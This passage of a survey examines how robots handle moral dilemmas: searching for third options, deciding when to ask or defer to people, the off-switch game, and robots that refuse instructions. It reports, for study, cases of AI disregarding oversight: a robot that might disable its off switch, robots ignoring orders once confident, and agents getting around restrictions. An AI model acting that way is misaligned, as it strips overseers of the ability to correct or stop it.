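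Sarathy and Scheutz prove that a program can always determine whether a problem is a MacGyver problem, because the number of states is finite and the program could check them all. In the worst case, however, the check needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It also needs both the robot's model of the world and a complete one, and a robot with the complete model would have no MacGyver problems. They acknowledge that a robot doesn't know that it is facing one.

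### Guessing, testing and learning new actions

A robot that can't be sure what its model lacks can still make guesses. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes them. It might guess, for example, that pressing a certain button turns on the kitchen light. Each guess comes with a condition for checking it, and in this example the robot must be in the kitchen. The planner adds a large penalty to any action that relies on an unchecked guess, so the robot usually checks first.

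Planners that can add to their own models have been tested on real robots. One robot had to turn off a living-room light and found two switches. It pressed the first, went to the living room, saw that the light was still on, and then tried the second, which worked. Another had to set a microwave to 40 seconds. It predicted that a button would add ten seconds, saw that it added only five, and changed its plan. In simulation, planners that could not add to their models consistently failed. Planners that treated the additions as uncertain did better than those that treated them as facts.

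In this method the robot's list of actions stays fixed. The robot could always press buttons, and it learned what pressing them did. That would be enough for Mr Smith's robot, which can already talk. "Mentioning his grandchildren may motivate him" is a guess about the effect of talking, and the robot can test it by seeing whether he gets up.

Other methods do produce new actions. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) describes earlier work in which a robot cut the actions it knew into segments to discover new ones. In *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), Li, Mishra and colleagues have robots learn from failure. A simulated robot that fails to get a hammer out of a closed drawer learns by trial and error to pull the drawer open. It then learns the concept of an open drawer, which lets the planner use the new skill elsewhere, such as before putting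 something away. Across four simulated settings, the robots succeeded on 70% of tasks that combined things in new ways.

However, the learning took place in a simulator that the researchers could reset after each failure, on tasks they had chosen to provoke failures. Designers could use the method to give a robot more options before it faces a dilemma, but it is less suitable for a robot already in one, because a real setting such as a hospital ward can't be reset.

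A robot that controls its movements with a large general-purpose model might find a new option on the spot. *RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets simulated two-armed robots 200 tasks that require some ingenuity. To pick up a bank card lying flat on a table, for example, the robot may first have to push it to the edge. Many tasks are versions of other tasks, altered so that the usual solution no longer works or a useful-looking tool is useless. Unlike the problems in MoralityGym, these tasks are meant to have a solution, and a program rejected any whose proposed solution was not feasible.

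On ten families of tasks, a robot running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 35.0% of the time on the original versions and 27.7% on altered ones that blocked the usual solution. The best specialised robot model managed 13.4% and 9.3%, even after training on human demonstrations. Some of these failures are due to imperfect perception and movement, since a planner using the much older GPT-4o reached 60.8% and 44.4% when given perfect information about the objects and flawless movements. Its success also fell on the altered versions, so better perception and movement would not be enough. None of the tasks involves a norm, but a robot that can't get a card off a table in an unusual way is unlikely to improvise well in an emergency.

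### A rescue robot that changes its next step

Sometimes a robot already has the actions it needs and only has to use them differently. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle on a grid. A user tells the vehicle to rescue a particular person before a deadline, but entering a hazard zone, such as an area on fire, breaks a norm. The paper compares several agents that can all move, pick people up and drop them off.

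The agent that simply follows the norm looks one action ahead. If its next action is *a* and it is in state *s*, it compares the state that *a* would produce, *a(s)*, with the states that its other possible actions would produce. If the norm ranks the result of some action *b* higher, the agent swaps *b* for *a* and leaves the rest of its task list alone:

[*a*, t₂, …, tₙ] becomes [*b*, t₂, …, tₙ] if *b(s)* is preferable to *a(s)*

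In their example, the user wants the vehicle to rescue John. The direct route crosses several hazard cells, so the vehicle seems to have to either break the norm or miss the deadline. But a longer route around the hazards reaches him in time, because hazards also slow the vehicle down. Entering an ordinary cell takes one unit of time and entering a hazard cell takes six, so a detour is quicker if it adds fewer than five steps for each hazard cell it avoids.

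On 1,000 random maps, the agent that followed the norm rescued the assigned person 81.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for an agent that ignored it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues then removed the time penalty for entering hazards but still counted each entry as a violation. Because breaking the norm no longer wasted time, the agent that ignored it rescued the assigned person every time, while the agent that followed it did so 81.1% of the time.

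Most of those losses were probably genuine dilemmas within the simulation. Each map had five square, 16-cell hazard zones placed at random on a 400-cell grid. Allowing for overlaps, the zones covered about 18% of the grid on average. If people were equally likely to be anywhere, about 18% of them were inside a zone, and no repair rule could let a vehicle reach them if it was not allowed to enter hazards.

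The other agents also look for extra people to rescue, which shows how a third option can be worse than it looks. One of them avoids hazards but makes a detour whenever this raises its score. On its way to John, it goes to pick up Sheila and misses John's deadline. The score includes a penalty of 100 for each death, but the agent calculates it only up to when Sheila is on board, so it ignores what happens to John after that. Without the time penalty for hazards, this agent rescued the assigned person 50.7% of the time, compared with 81.1% for an agent that first checked whether it could still reach that person in time. The agent that checked also rescued more people in total, 1.54 per mission compared with 1.36.

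Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote these rules for victims, hazards and rescues, and say that other kinds of work would need their own rules. The grid also helps the agents, because it makes the alternatives to any step easy to list.

### When to stop looking

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes that a machine should start by assuming that a moral conflict has a solution. Suppose one patient wants a breeze and another in the same room is sensitive to cold. A robot nurse could put a quiet fan by the first patient instead of opening the window. If the machine finds no such option, it should weigh the losses and choose. Yaacov leaves open how it should decide when to stop looking.

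When the search is purely mental and the deadline is fixed, a robot can look for another option until it has just enough time left to act. In Kasenberg and colleagues' example, the train reaches the junction in ten seconds. Suppose a robot is driving and needs two seconds to throw the switch. It can search for eight seconds and still throw the switch if it finds nothing better. If each second of search has a 5% chance of turning up a way to save everyone, the chance of finding nothing in eight seconds is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Throwing the switch without searching would kill one person, so searching first reduces the expected number of deaths from 1 to about 0.66.

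The ninth second is a different matter. If the robot uses it to search and finds nothing, it can no longer throw the switch in time and five people die. The expected number of deaths is then 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, compared with 1 if it throws the switch. To justify searching past the eighth second, the robot would need at least an 80% chance of success. In general, it should search for another moment only if

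p × (L − N) > D

where p is the chance that the search succeeds in that moment, L is the cost of the lesser violation, N is the cost of the new option, and D is the expected extra harm from the delay. During the first eight seconds D is zero, so any chance of success is worth taking. With the broken glass, D is so large that the robot should not search at all.

*Cognitive Friction* (2026) uses a similar rule for software agents, which stop gathering information when they estimate that more of it is no longer worth the effort. A program following this kind of rule evaluates only the next step, so it can stop too early when an idea needs several seconds of thought before it has any chance of working.

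The robot also needs time to carry out the plan it finds. If the way of saving everyone takes four seconds, the robot has to find it within six, and its chance of success drops to about 26%. The planner in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) estimates the latest time at which each unfinished plan could start, and favours plans that it is likely to finish by then. Dividing planning time equally between options can leave none of them ready in time. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) gives the example of someone who could travel by train or taxi, splits the time between the two, and finishes neither plan in time.

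The 34% figure generously assumes that the chance of success stays the same each second and that a solution exists. If the obvious ideas come first and the chance halves every second, an eight-second search succeeds only about 10% of the time. If the chance stays the same but there is only a 50% chance that a solution exists, the overall chance of success is about 17%. A robot that began with that 50% estimate and found nothing in eight seconds should still think there is a 40% chance that it missed a solution.

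Eight seconds is also a short time for current robots. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a robot that uses a frontier model to deliberate makes one decision every several to forty seconds, so it might make only one decision before the junction, or none. The situation can also change while the robot deliberates. In a game in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), an agent steered a snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. The scores of planning agents fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time pressure increased.

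Training can help an agent choose how long to think. *Engagement Process* (2026) compares two agents that could make this choice. One, trained in a setting where thinking took no time, picked the slowest mode in over 93% of cases and missed 79.0% of its deadlines once thinking took real time. The other, trained in a setting where thinking did take time, used the slowest mode 21.2% of the time and missed no deadlines. A robot trained only on dilemmas with unlimited time may therefore be badly prepared for a real one.

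### Trying something to see what it does

Unlike thinking about an option, trying it can make matters worse. Suppose the cab of the train contains a lever that the robot has never used. Pulling it has a 5% chance of stopping the train and a 1% chance of jamming the switch, and otherwise does nothing. Pulling it and then throwing the switch if necessary gives 0.94 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.99 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the 1 expected from throwing the switch at once. If the chance of jamming is 2%, the figure is 1.03, so the robot should leave the lever alone.

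A physical trial is worth the risk if

s × (L − N) > h × (W − L)

where s is the chance that it works, h is the chance that it makes things worse, and W is the cost if it does. L and N are the costs of the lesser violation and the new option, as before. On the train, stopping in time saves one life and jamming the switch costs four more, so a lever must be more than four times as likely to work as to do damage. Shouting at the workers easily passes, and so does mentioning the grandchildren, because if Mr Smith is unmoved, the robot is back where it started.

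A trial also takes time that the robot could spend thinking. Trying the safer lever saves 0.01 lives on average, while a second of thought with a 5% chance of success saves 0.05. Unless the robot can do both at once, it should think first and try the lever only if it runs out of ideas.

The robot has to estimate s and h, which is difficult when it doesn't know what the lever does. Xiao and colleagues' robots avoid estimating such probabilities because language models do not yet give reliable ones. Their planner assumes its guesses are right and makes a new plan if they turn out to be wrong. The researchers admit that this may be too optimistic when a decision involves serious risk. It is fine for light switches, which the robot can press again, but in the train case the consequences of a wrong guess matter most.

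Coles and colleagues similarly argue that when a planner can act before it has a complete plan, a bad decision to act is often fatal, whereas thinking about the wrong thing wastes only a little effort. They still think the planner should sometimes act before it finishes planning. For example, if a truck is backing towards a driverless car, the car should probably get out of the way now and work out its route later.

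Without good estimates, a sensible rule of thumb is to try only actions that leave the lesser violation available. The robot may also be able to test options in simulation. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a robot looking for a substitute tool first works out which properties of the usual tool matter. It then simulates the task with those properties changed, and uses the substitute only if the simulation predicts success. The robot can therefore search without physical trials, as long as the simulator accurately models whatever might go wrong.

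### Side effects that no norm covers

A program that had to come up with the new action for Mr Smith might suggest hiding his television remote until he has done his exercises. If nobody has given hiding things a value, and the program treats missing values as zero, this plan passes all three of Lindner and colleagues' tests, just as the reminder does. A person who thought of this plan would probably notice that it is a mean thing to do to a sick man, and would give it a negative value.

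A serious problem for any robot that invents its own options is that a new action may do harm that no norm mentions, because designers write norms with certain actions in mind. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex setting is incomplete, so an agent's actions may always have unexpected bad consequences. Searching for a way out of a dilemma makes such consequences more likely, because the search discards plans that break a listed norm but keeps plans whose harm is not listed, along with the harmless ones. An agent that is good at finding unlisted actions may also be good at getting around restrictions, as some language-model agents have done.

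Side effects can also make the robot's existing knowledge wrong. Li and colleagues describe a robot that learns to push a block away from a hammer. The push may disturb a nearby drawer, and the robot's old test for whether a drawer is open then becomes unreliable. They retrain old concepts like this one whenever the robot learns a new skill. When they skipped this step in a block-stacking task, success on new problems fell from 84% to 47%.

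Known actions have side effects too. Lindner and colleagues note that two of their tests permit lying to Mr Smith only if one assumes the lie does no long-term harm, such as a loss of trust. So a robot that sticks to the options it started with can still cause unmodelled harm. But designers have had a chance to think about those options, and people may have seen the robot use them many times.

One reply is to have the robot prefer actions that change little. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) mentions this approach but notes that existing measures of impact are hard to apply where an agent can't observe everything it affects. Hiding a remote control would also count as low impact on most such measures, since it moves one small object. A strong preference for low impact favours doing nothing, which is one of the bad options in many dilemmas.

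Reversibility seems a better guide. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says that a software agent's action has side effects if it changes one of a list of outside things, such as bank accounts or messages to other people, and the agent can't freely and instantly undo the change by itself. A robot could then experiment with actions that it can undo and be much more careful with the rest. But somebody has to write the list, and they could easily leave off Mr Smith's trust in the robot, which giving back the remote control would not necessarily restore.

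Having a person review a new action before the robot uses it may be the most reliable check. This is easy enough when the robot finds the action in a simulator months in advance, because its designers can add a value or a norm along with the action. When the robot finds the action in the middle of a dilemma, the check depends on whether anyone is available to answer and what happens while the robot waits.

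## When asking or waiting is worth its cost

A robot gains from asking a person only if the answer might change what it does or what it is allowed to do, and asking usually takes time. To judge whether asking is worthwhile, decision theorists calculate the value of information, which is the difference between how well the robot can expect to do after hearing the answer and how well it can expect to do if it acts now. The robot should ask if this value outweighs the delay and any other drawbacks of asking.

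### Cake or death

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, apply this idea to moral choices. They model a choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. It also specifies what the agent may observe and how likely each observation is. The agent assigns each state a probability, which it revises as observations come in. In this version, the hidden facts include what is right, and the agent can ask as one of its actions.

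Their first example comes from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that baking people cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing people is. It can bake one cake, which is worth 1 if cakes are right, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is right. The wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask a companion who knows the answer, without penalty.

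| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Bake at once | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is right | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

The agent should therefore ask. However, some agents designed to learn their values would avoid finding out what those values are. The blog post *Cake, or death!* describes one that judges its future actions by its present mixture of values. It values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, whatever the companion might say. Asking leads to one or the other with equal probability, so its expected value is only 1, and the agent scores higher by killing at once. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the right values as a fact about the world, so their agent cannot make its objective easier to meet by staying ignorant.

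They also point out that their agent won't ask if asking carries a very large penalty, which they see as a safeguard. For example, it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. But in Cake or Death the same property is alarming, because if the penalty for asking were more than 0.5, the agent's best policy would be to kill three people without asking. This happens because killing people wrongly scores 0, the same as baking an unwanted cake. If it scored −3, killing without asking would score 0 on average, and an agent that didn't ask would bake. A robot's behavior when it can't ask depends heavily on how its designers score its mistakes.

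### The burning room

In the second example, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot can see whether there is a fire, but it doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the short route has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object has a 5% chance of burning before the robot gets there. Fetching the object is worth 10 by the short route and 6 by the long one. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 if the person cares more about the robot and 5 if not, and the penalty for asking is 0.5.

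Abel and colleagues calculated the value of three policies, so the robot did not learn by trial and error. Without a fire, it should take the short route and not ask, because no answer would change its choice. With a fire, they give these values (leaving out a small discount for the delay):

| Policy | Person cares more about the robot | Person cares more about the object |
|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
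| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then choose | 5.2 | 6.0 |

They conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire, but by their own figures that depends on what it believes beforehand. An answer helps only if the person cares more about the object, and then it adds 0.8. Since asking has a cost of 0.5, the robot should ask only if it is already at least 62.5% sure that the person does. If it thinks this is 50% likely, asking is worth 5.6 on average and the long route is worth 5.7, so it should take the long route without asking.

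The 6.5 is also doubtful. The −11 is based on the object being lost if the robot burns, while the 6.5 is based on the object getting out anyway. If the object is lost in both cases, the short route is worth −0.5 even when the person cares more about the object. The long route is then always better, so no question is worth asking.

The model is sound, and its corrected figures show that a robot that has found a good third option may not need to ask. A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the robot's choice. The long route is a tolerable compromise whatever the person prefers, so asking can improve the outcome only a little.

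### The medication robot with invented figures

Scheutz and Malle's medication robot, whose patient is in severe pain and whose supervisor does not answer, is a fuller example. They give no figures, so those below are invented. Suppose a nurse can give permission and, unlike in the original story, the robot is unsure about the drug, which has a 0.9 probability of being safe. The penalty is 100 for giving an unsafe drug, 2 for giving any drug without permission, and 8 for withholding it. Each minute of waiting adds 0.5.

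Giving the drug at once has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 + 2 = 12, while withholding it has a loss of 8. A reliable nurse would permit a safe drug and forbid an unsafe one, so a robot that asks would withhold the drug only one time in ten. Asking therefore has an expected loss of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, plus the loss from waiting. Asking is better than withholding as long as the wait adds less than 7.2, which means a wait of less than 14.4 minutes.

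Nurses make mistakes and are sometimes too busy to answer. If the nurse gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the robot will sometimes withhold a safe drug (0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.72), rightly withhold an unsafe one (0.1 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.72), or give an unsafe one (0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1), for a total expected loss of 2.44. If the nurse is reliable but the robot gets an answer only half the time, it otherwise waits and then withholds the drug, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.4.

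| The nurse | Expected cost before waiting | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and reachable | 0.8 | 14.4 minutes |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 2.44 | 11.1 minutes |
| Reliable, reached half the time | 4.4 | 7.2 minutes |
| Wrong 10% of the time, reached half the time | 5.22 | 5.6 minutes |

With these figures, it is still well worth asking a nurse who sometimes makes mistakes. If the answer came instantly, asking would be better than withholding the drug as long as the nurse's error rate stayed below about 44%. The robot loses more when the nurse is often out of reach than when the nurse is sometimes wrong, which is another reason to have a second person on call.

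The table assumes that the robot knows how long it will have to wait. If it doesn't, it has to decide each minute whether to keep waiting. Another minute is worth waiting if the chance that a reliable nurse answers in that minute, multiplied by the 7.2 that an answer saves, is greater than 0.5, which requires a chance of about 7% or more. The time it has already waited doesn't matter. The robot should keep waiting after 14 minutes if the nurse is about to pick up, and should stop after one minute if it learns that the line will be down until evening.

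The robot should also treat silence as evidence that the line may be dead. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the line is working, and that if the line is working, the nurse has a 20% chance of answering in any given minute. The chance of an answer in the first minute is 10%, so the robot should wait. Each silent minute makes it more likely that the line is dead, and after three of them the chance of an answer in the next minute has fallen to 6.8%. The robot should then stop waiting and withhold the drug, which is its best option without the nurse.

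### Which cases to hand over

A robot that faces many cases needs a general rule for which ones to hand to a person. Researchers call this problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two programs together, one that makes predictions and one that decides, for each case, whether the machine or a human expert should have the final say. The aim is to minimise

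expected loss = (machine's loss on the cases it keeps) + (expert's loss + cost of asking, on the cases it hands over)

If every error counts equally, the best rule is to hand over a case *x* when

P(machine is wrong on *x*) ≥ P(expert is wrong on *x*) + cost of asking

Older methods applied the same penalty to handing any case over to a person. Under that assumption, the machine should hand over the cases where its confidence is lowest. But people also find some cases harder than others, and these are often the same cases the machine would hand over.

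For example, suppose the medication robot has to identify two packets of pills (these figures are invented as well). One label is smudged. The robot has a 40% chance of misreading it, and the nurse, looking through a poor camera, has a 45% chance. The other label is clear, but a doctor may have changed the prescription by phone last night. The robot has a 10% chance of being wrong about that packet, and the nurse has a 1% chance. Asking the nurse about the clear label would prevent nine errors per hundred cases, while asking about the smudged one would add five, even though the robot is much less sure about it.

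*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) compared ways of dividing a set of images between people and a machine. Sorting the images by the predicted difference between human and machine error worked better than sorting them by the machine's uncertainty alone. Sorting by uncertainty still gave better results than leaving all the images to the machine or all of them to people.

Deferring can also waste the machine's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a task with four possible answers that depend on two clues. The machine has one clue and the expert has the other, so neither can always get the answer alone. Even a perfect deferral rule, which picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, sometimes fails because both are wrong. The machine could do better by asking for the expert's view and combining it with its own clue. This is a good reason for a robot to ask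 before it defers, or at least to tell the person what it has observed when it hands over the decision.

### Letting a person stop the robot

So far the robot has simply accepted the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would have reason to. In their game, a robot is considering an action that has some value U for a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

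Δ = (expected value if the person decides) − (the larger of E[U] and 0)

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Δ equals the smaller of the expected gain from the cases where the action is good and the expected loss from those where it is bad.

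The medication example closely matches this game if we leave out the penalty for acting without permission and treat withholding the drug as switching off. Giving the drug is then worth 8 with probability 0.9 and −92 with probability 0.1, so the expected gain is 7.2 and the expected loss is 9.2. Δ is the smaller of the two, 7.2, which is also what the reliable nurse's answer was worth. The off-switch game is the same problem with no penalty for waiting.

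The result depends on the robot being uncertain and on the person judging well. If the robot is sure what U is, it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would defer more readily but be worse at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

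Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders and gradually learns from them what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better than one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows only the right orders. But in simulations, robots whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant things were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

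Suppose the nurse forbids the drug because the patient is having surgery at noon. If the robot's model of what matters includes only pain and side effects, the robot can't make sense of the refusal and may conclude that the nurse has made a mistake. Its model is missing a reason, much as the vacuum robot's model was missing the option of warning people.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey at first and check how many of the orders fit its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right for the nurse's refusal, though a robot in a rare emergency may never have seen ten similar orders to check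 its model against.

### Robots and agents that decide when to ask

Many systems ask for help when their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead had language-model agents calculate how much a question was worth. The agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and generates possible answers to each question. It then asks the best question if the expected gain is greater than the cost. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 if correct, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. A level of doubt that is acceptable for the animal may be too high for the illness, so no single threshold suits both. With a cost of 0.01 per question, the agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. Across all tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions.

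The method needs good probabilities, and agents are not very good at providing them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. In the medication example, suppose the drug is safe with probability 0.9 but the robot believes the figure is 0.99. The robot then estimates the expected loss from giving the drug without permission as 3 instead of 12, so it gives the drug at once if it expects to wait more than about six minutes for the nurse.

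Physical robots have a similar problem with thresholds. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) warns that a common statistical method, which keeps a set of actions likely to include the right one, can produce such large sets that the robot asks too often. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, because one doubtful early movement can affect the rest of the task.

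A robot also needs to know whether the person is likely to be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot on records of simulated missions to predict how far it would get alone and how much a person's help would add. In training, it earned a reward for requests that led to progress and lost points for requests it turned out not to need. It also earned a point for asking when it was stuck, even if nobody came.

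They then had twenty people supervise a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking the objects it detected. Each person did three ten-minute missions:

| | No requests | Requests by fixed thresholds | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload reported by the supervisor (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

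The robot asked less often, explored more and gave its supervisors less work. It mostly asked when it predicted that it would make little progress alone, and it asked more often when it predicted that the person would be helpful, in line with the learning-to-defer rule. However, the supervisors were mostly novices, and the only risk was leaving ground unexplored.

Software agents have improved quickly at noticing that they need to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or obscured. The agents could question a simulated colleague who knew the answers. In spring 2026, leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the details, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask. By December, the best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for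 the benchmark was about 80, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 77. Claude Opus 4.6, which led in spring with 24%, now scores 38, so part of the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, though most of it seems to be real.

How often an agent asks also depends on its instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents that they would fail if they did not ask. The average number of questions OpenAI's Codex asked rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7% to 53%. The same kind of instruction had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Code, which solved only 12% of tasks. A designer who wants a robot to ask before it breaks a norm may therefore have to test the instruction on each model.

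### When the robot needs permission instead of information

In Scheutz and Malle's original story, the robot already knows that the drug is safe. With the same invented penalties, the penalty is then 2 for giving the drug without permission and 8 for withholding it. The nurse will say yes, so asking carries only the penalty for waiting and is worthwhile for up to four minutes. The robot gains the nurse's authority to give the drug, which removes the penalty of 2, but learns nothing new about the drug.

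When the drug was safe with probability 0.9, the answer was valuable only for the information it gave. Even if acting without permission had carried no penalty, the robot would still have asked and waited up to 14.4 minutes. An answer can remove uncertainty about facts or, as in the burning room, about what somebody wants. But if the robot knows all the facts and two norms still conflict, it needs someone with the authority to settle the conflict, because more information won't help.

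A robot that values answers only as information will miss that an answer can also give it permission. Dong and colleagues' formula measures how much an answer improves the agent's choice by changing its beliefs. If the robot is already certain that the drug is safe and that the nurse will agree, the answer won't change its beliefs, so the question is worth nothing under the formula and the robot gives the drug without asking. To avoid this, its designers have to model permission as something the answer can change.

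They also have to decide how serious it is to act without permission. If the penalty for doing so is 2, the robot gives the drug when the expected wait is more than four minutes. If the penalty is 20, the robot waits when the expected wait is up to 16 minutes and withholds the drug when it is longer. They can't tell which penalty is right from facts about the drug.

Suppose the nurse says no to a drug that the robot knows to be safe. If the penalty for giving it without permission is still only 2, the robot's best option is to give it anyway, and asking made no difference. The nurse has real authority only if a refusal rules the action out or makes the penalty much larger. In the off-switch game, a refusal binds the robot because the person can turn it off. Milli and colleagues' robots, by contrast, treat an order only as evidence of what the person wants, so they ignore it once they are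 confident enough that they know better.

The robot can also ask different people for permission and for facts. The patient can't give permission, but if the robot can't reach the nurse, it can still ask the patient about allergies and past reactions. Suppose the answers raise the probability that the drug is safe from 0.9 to 0.99. Giving it without permission now carries a penalty of 3, which is less than the 8 for withholding it. Most of the remaining difficulty is the conflict between relieving the pain and obeying the rule, rather than uncertainty about the facts.

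In HiL-Bench, 22% of the missing details are contradictory instructions. In one case, administrators have a special privilege under a requirement but not under other guidance. But each contradiction has a single correct answer on file, so the agent only has to find out which instruction the customer meant. A high score therefore does not show what an agent would do if both instructions were meant and nobody had the authority to drop one.

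Abel and colleagues leave open the related problem of what a robot should do when its teachers disagree about what is right. They suggest, among other things, that a single person should do all the teaching and take responsibility for whatever the robot does.

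## Robots programmed to question or refuse an instruction

Researchers have built robots that ask what an instruction means, look for another way to carry it out, or refuse it and give a reason. Several of these robots run on DIARC, control software from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations in which the researchers chose the instruction, the objects and the rules. Such a demonstration can show that the parts of a program work together in at least one case, but not how often the robot would refuse harmless instructions or accept harmful ones.

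### Checking a task action by action

Scheutz and Malle, who described the medication robot, also modified the part of DIARC that carries out tasks. It follows a script, which is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and in the new version it also has a list of impermissible actions. When an action in the script is on the list, the program goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a permissible action, or a whole new plan, to use instead.
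2. If it finds none, it consults a separate moral reasoning program, which may recommend going ahead anyway, for example because not acting would be worse.
3. If it gets no such recommendation, the script fails.

Kasenberg and colleagues later also recommended searching for other options first. The program records where it looked for alternatives and where the moral reasoner proposed an exception. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) presented a first attempt at a complete system of this kind. The system detects some norm violations, consults an ethical reasoner about dilemmas, and uses its records to justify its actions.

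Suppose the medication robot used this program, with "give a drug without permission" on its list. It would first look for another way to ease the pain, such as moving the patient. If that failed, the outcome would depend on the moral reasoner, which Scheutz and Malle treat as optional. Without one, the script would fail and the patient would stay in pain. The three steps don't include asking a person, so the robot would ask only if its script or planner included that step.

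The system misses some violations, partly because many norms concern outcomes rather than actions. It is easier to tell a robot to keep a patient hydrated than to list every action that might leave the patient dehydrated. But the program has to work out whether the state it is aiming for implies a forbidden one, and this reasoning might never finish. If the program stops early, it may miss a violation. Scheutz and Malle say it is unclear how best to limit the reasoning.

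### Which vase?

Robots usually ask what an ambiguous instruction means before they check whether any of its meanings is acceptable, and asking this early can cause problems. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when there are two. The robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, which suggests that it is willing to punch one of them. Even if it then refuses to punch Alice, it may still seem willing to punch Bob.

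Their program, which also runs on DIARC, first lists everything the instruction could mean and simulates each reading in a copy of its model of the world. It rejects any reading that the robot can't carry out or that involves a forbidden action or state. The robot's next step depends on how many readings are left.

Jackson and Williams demonstrated this with a simulated robot, two notebooks, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. The robot's rules forbade destroying anything or fetching the fragile vase.

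| Instruction | Acceptable readings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | 2 | Asks whether the person means the green one or the red one |
| Destroy the notebook | 0 | Refuses and gives the reason for each notebook |
| Get the vase | 1 | Announces that it assumes the person means the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and starts fetching |

If the robot had considered only the fragile vase, it would have faced a small apparent dilemma between disobeying the person and breaking the rule about the vase. The plastic vase is a third option, but only because the person's instruction was vague. If the person had asked for the fragile vase, the robot would have had to refuse.

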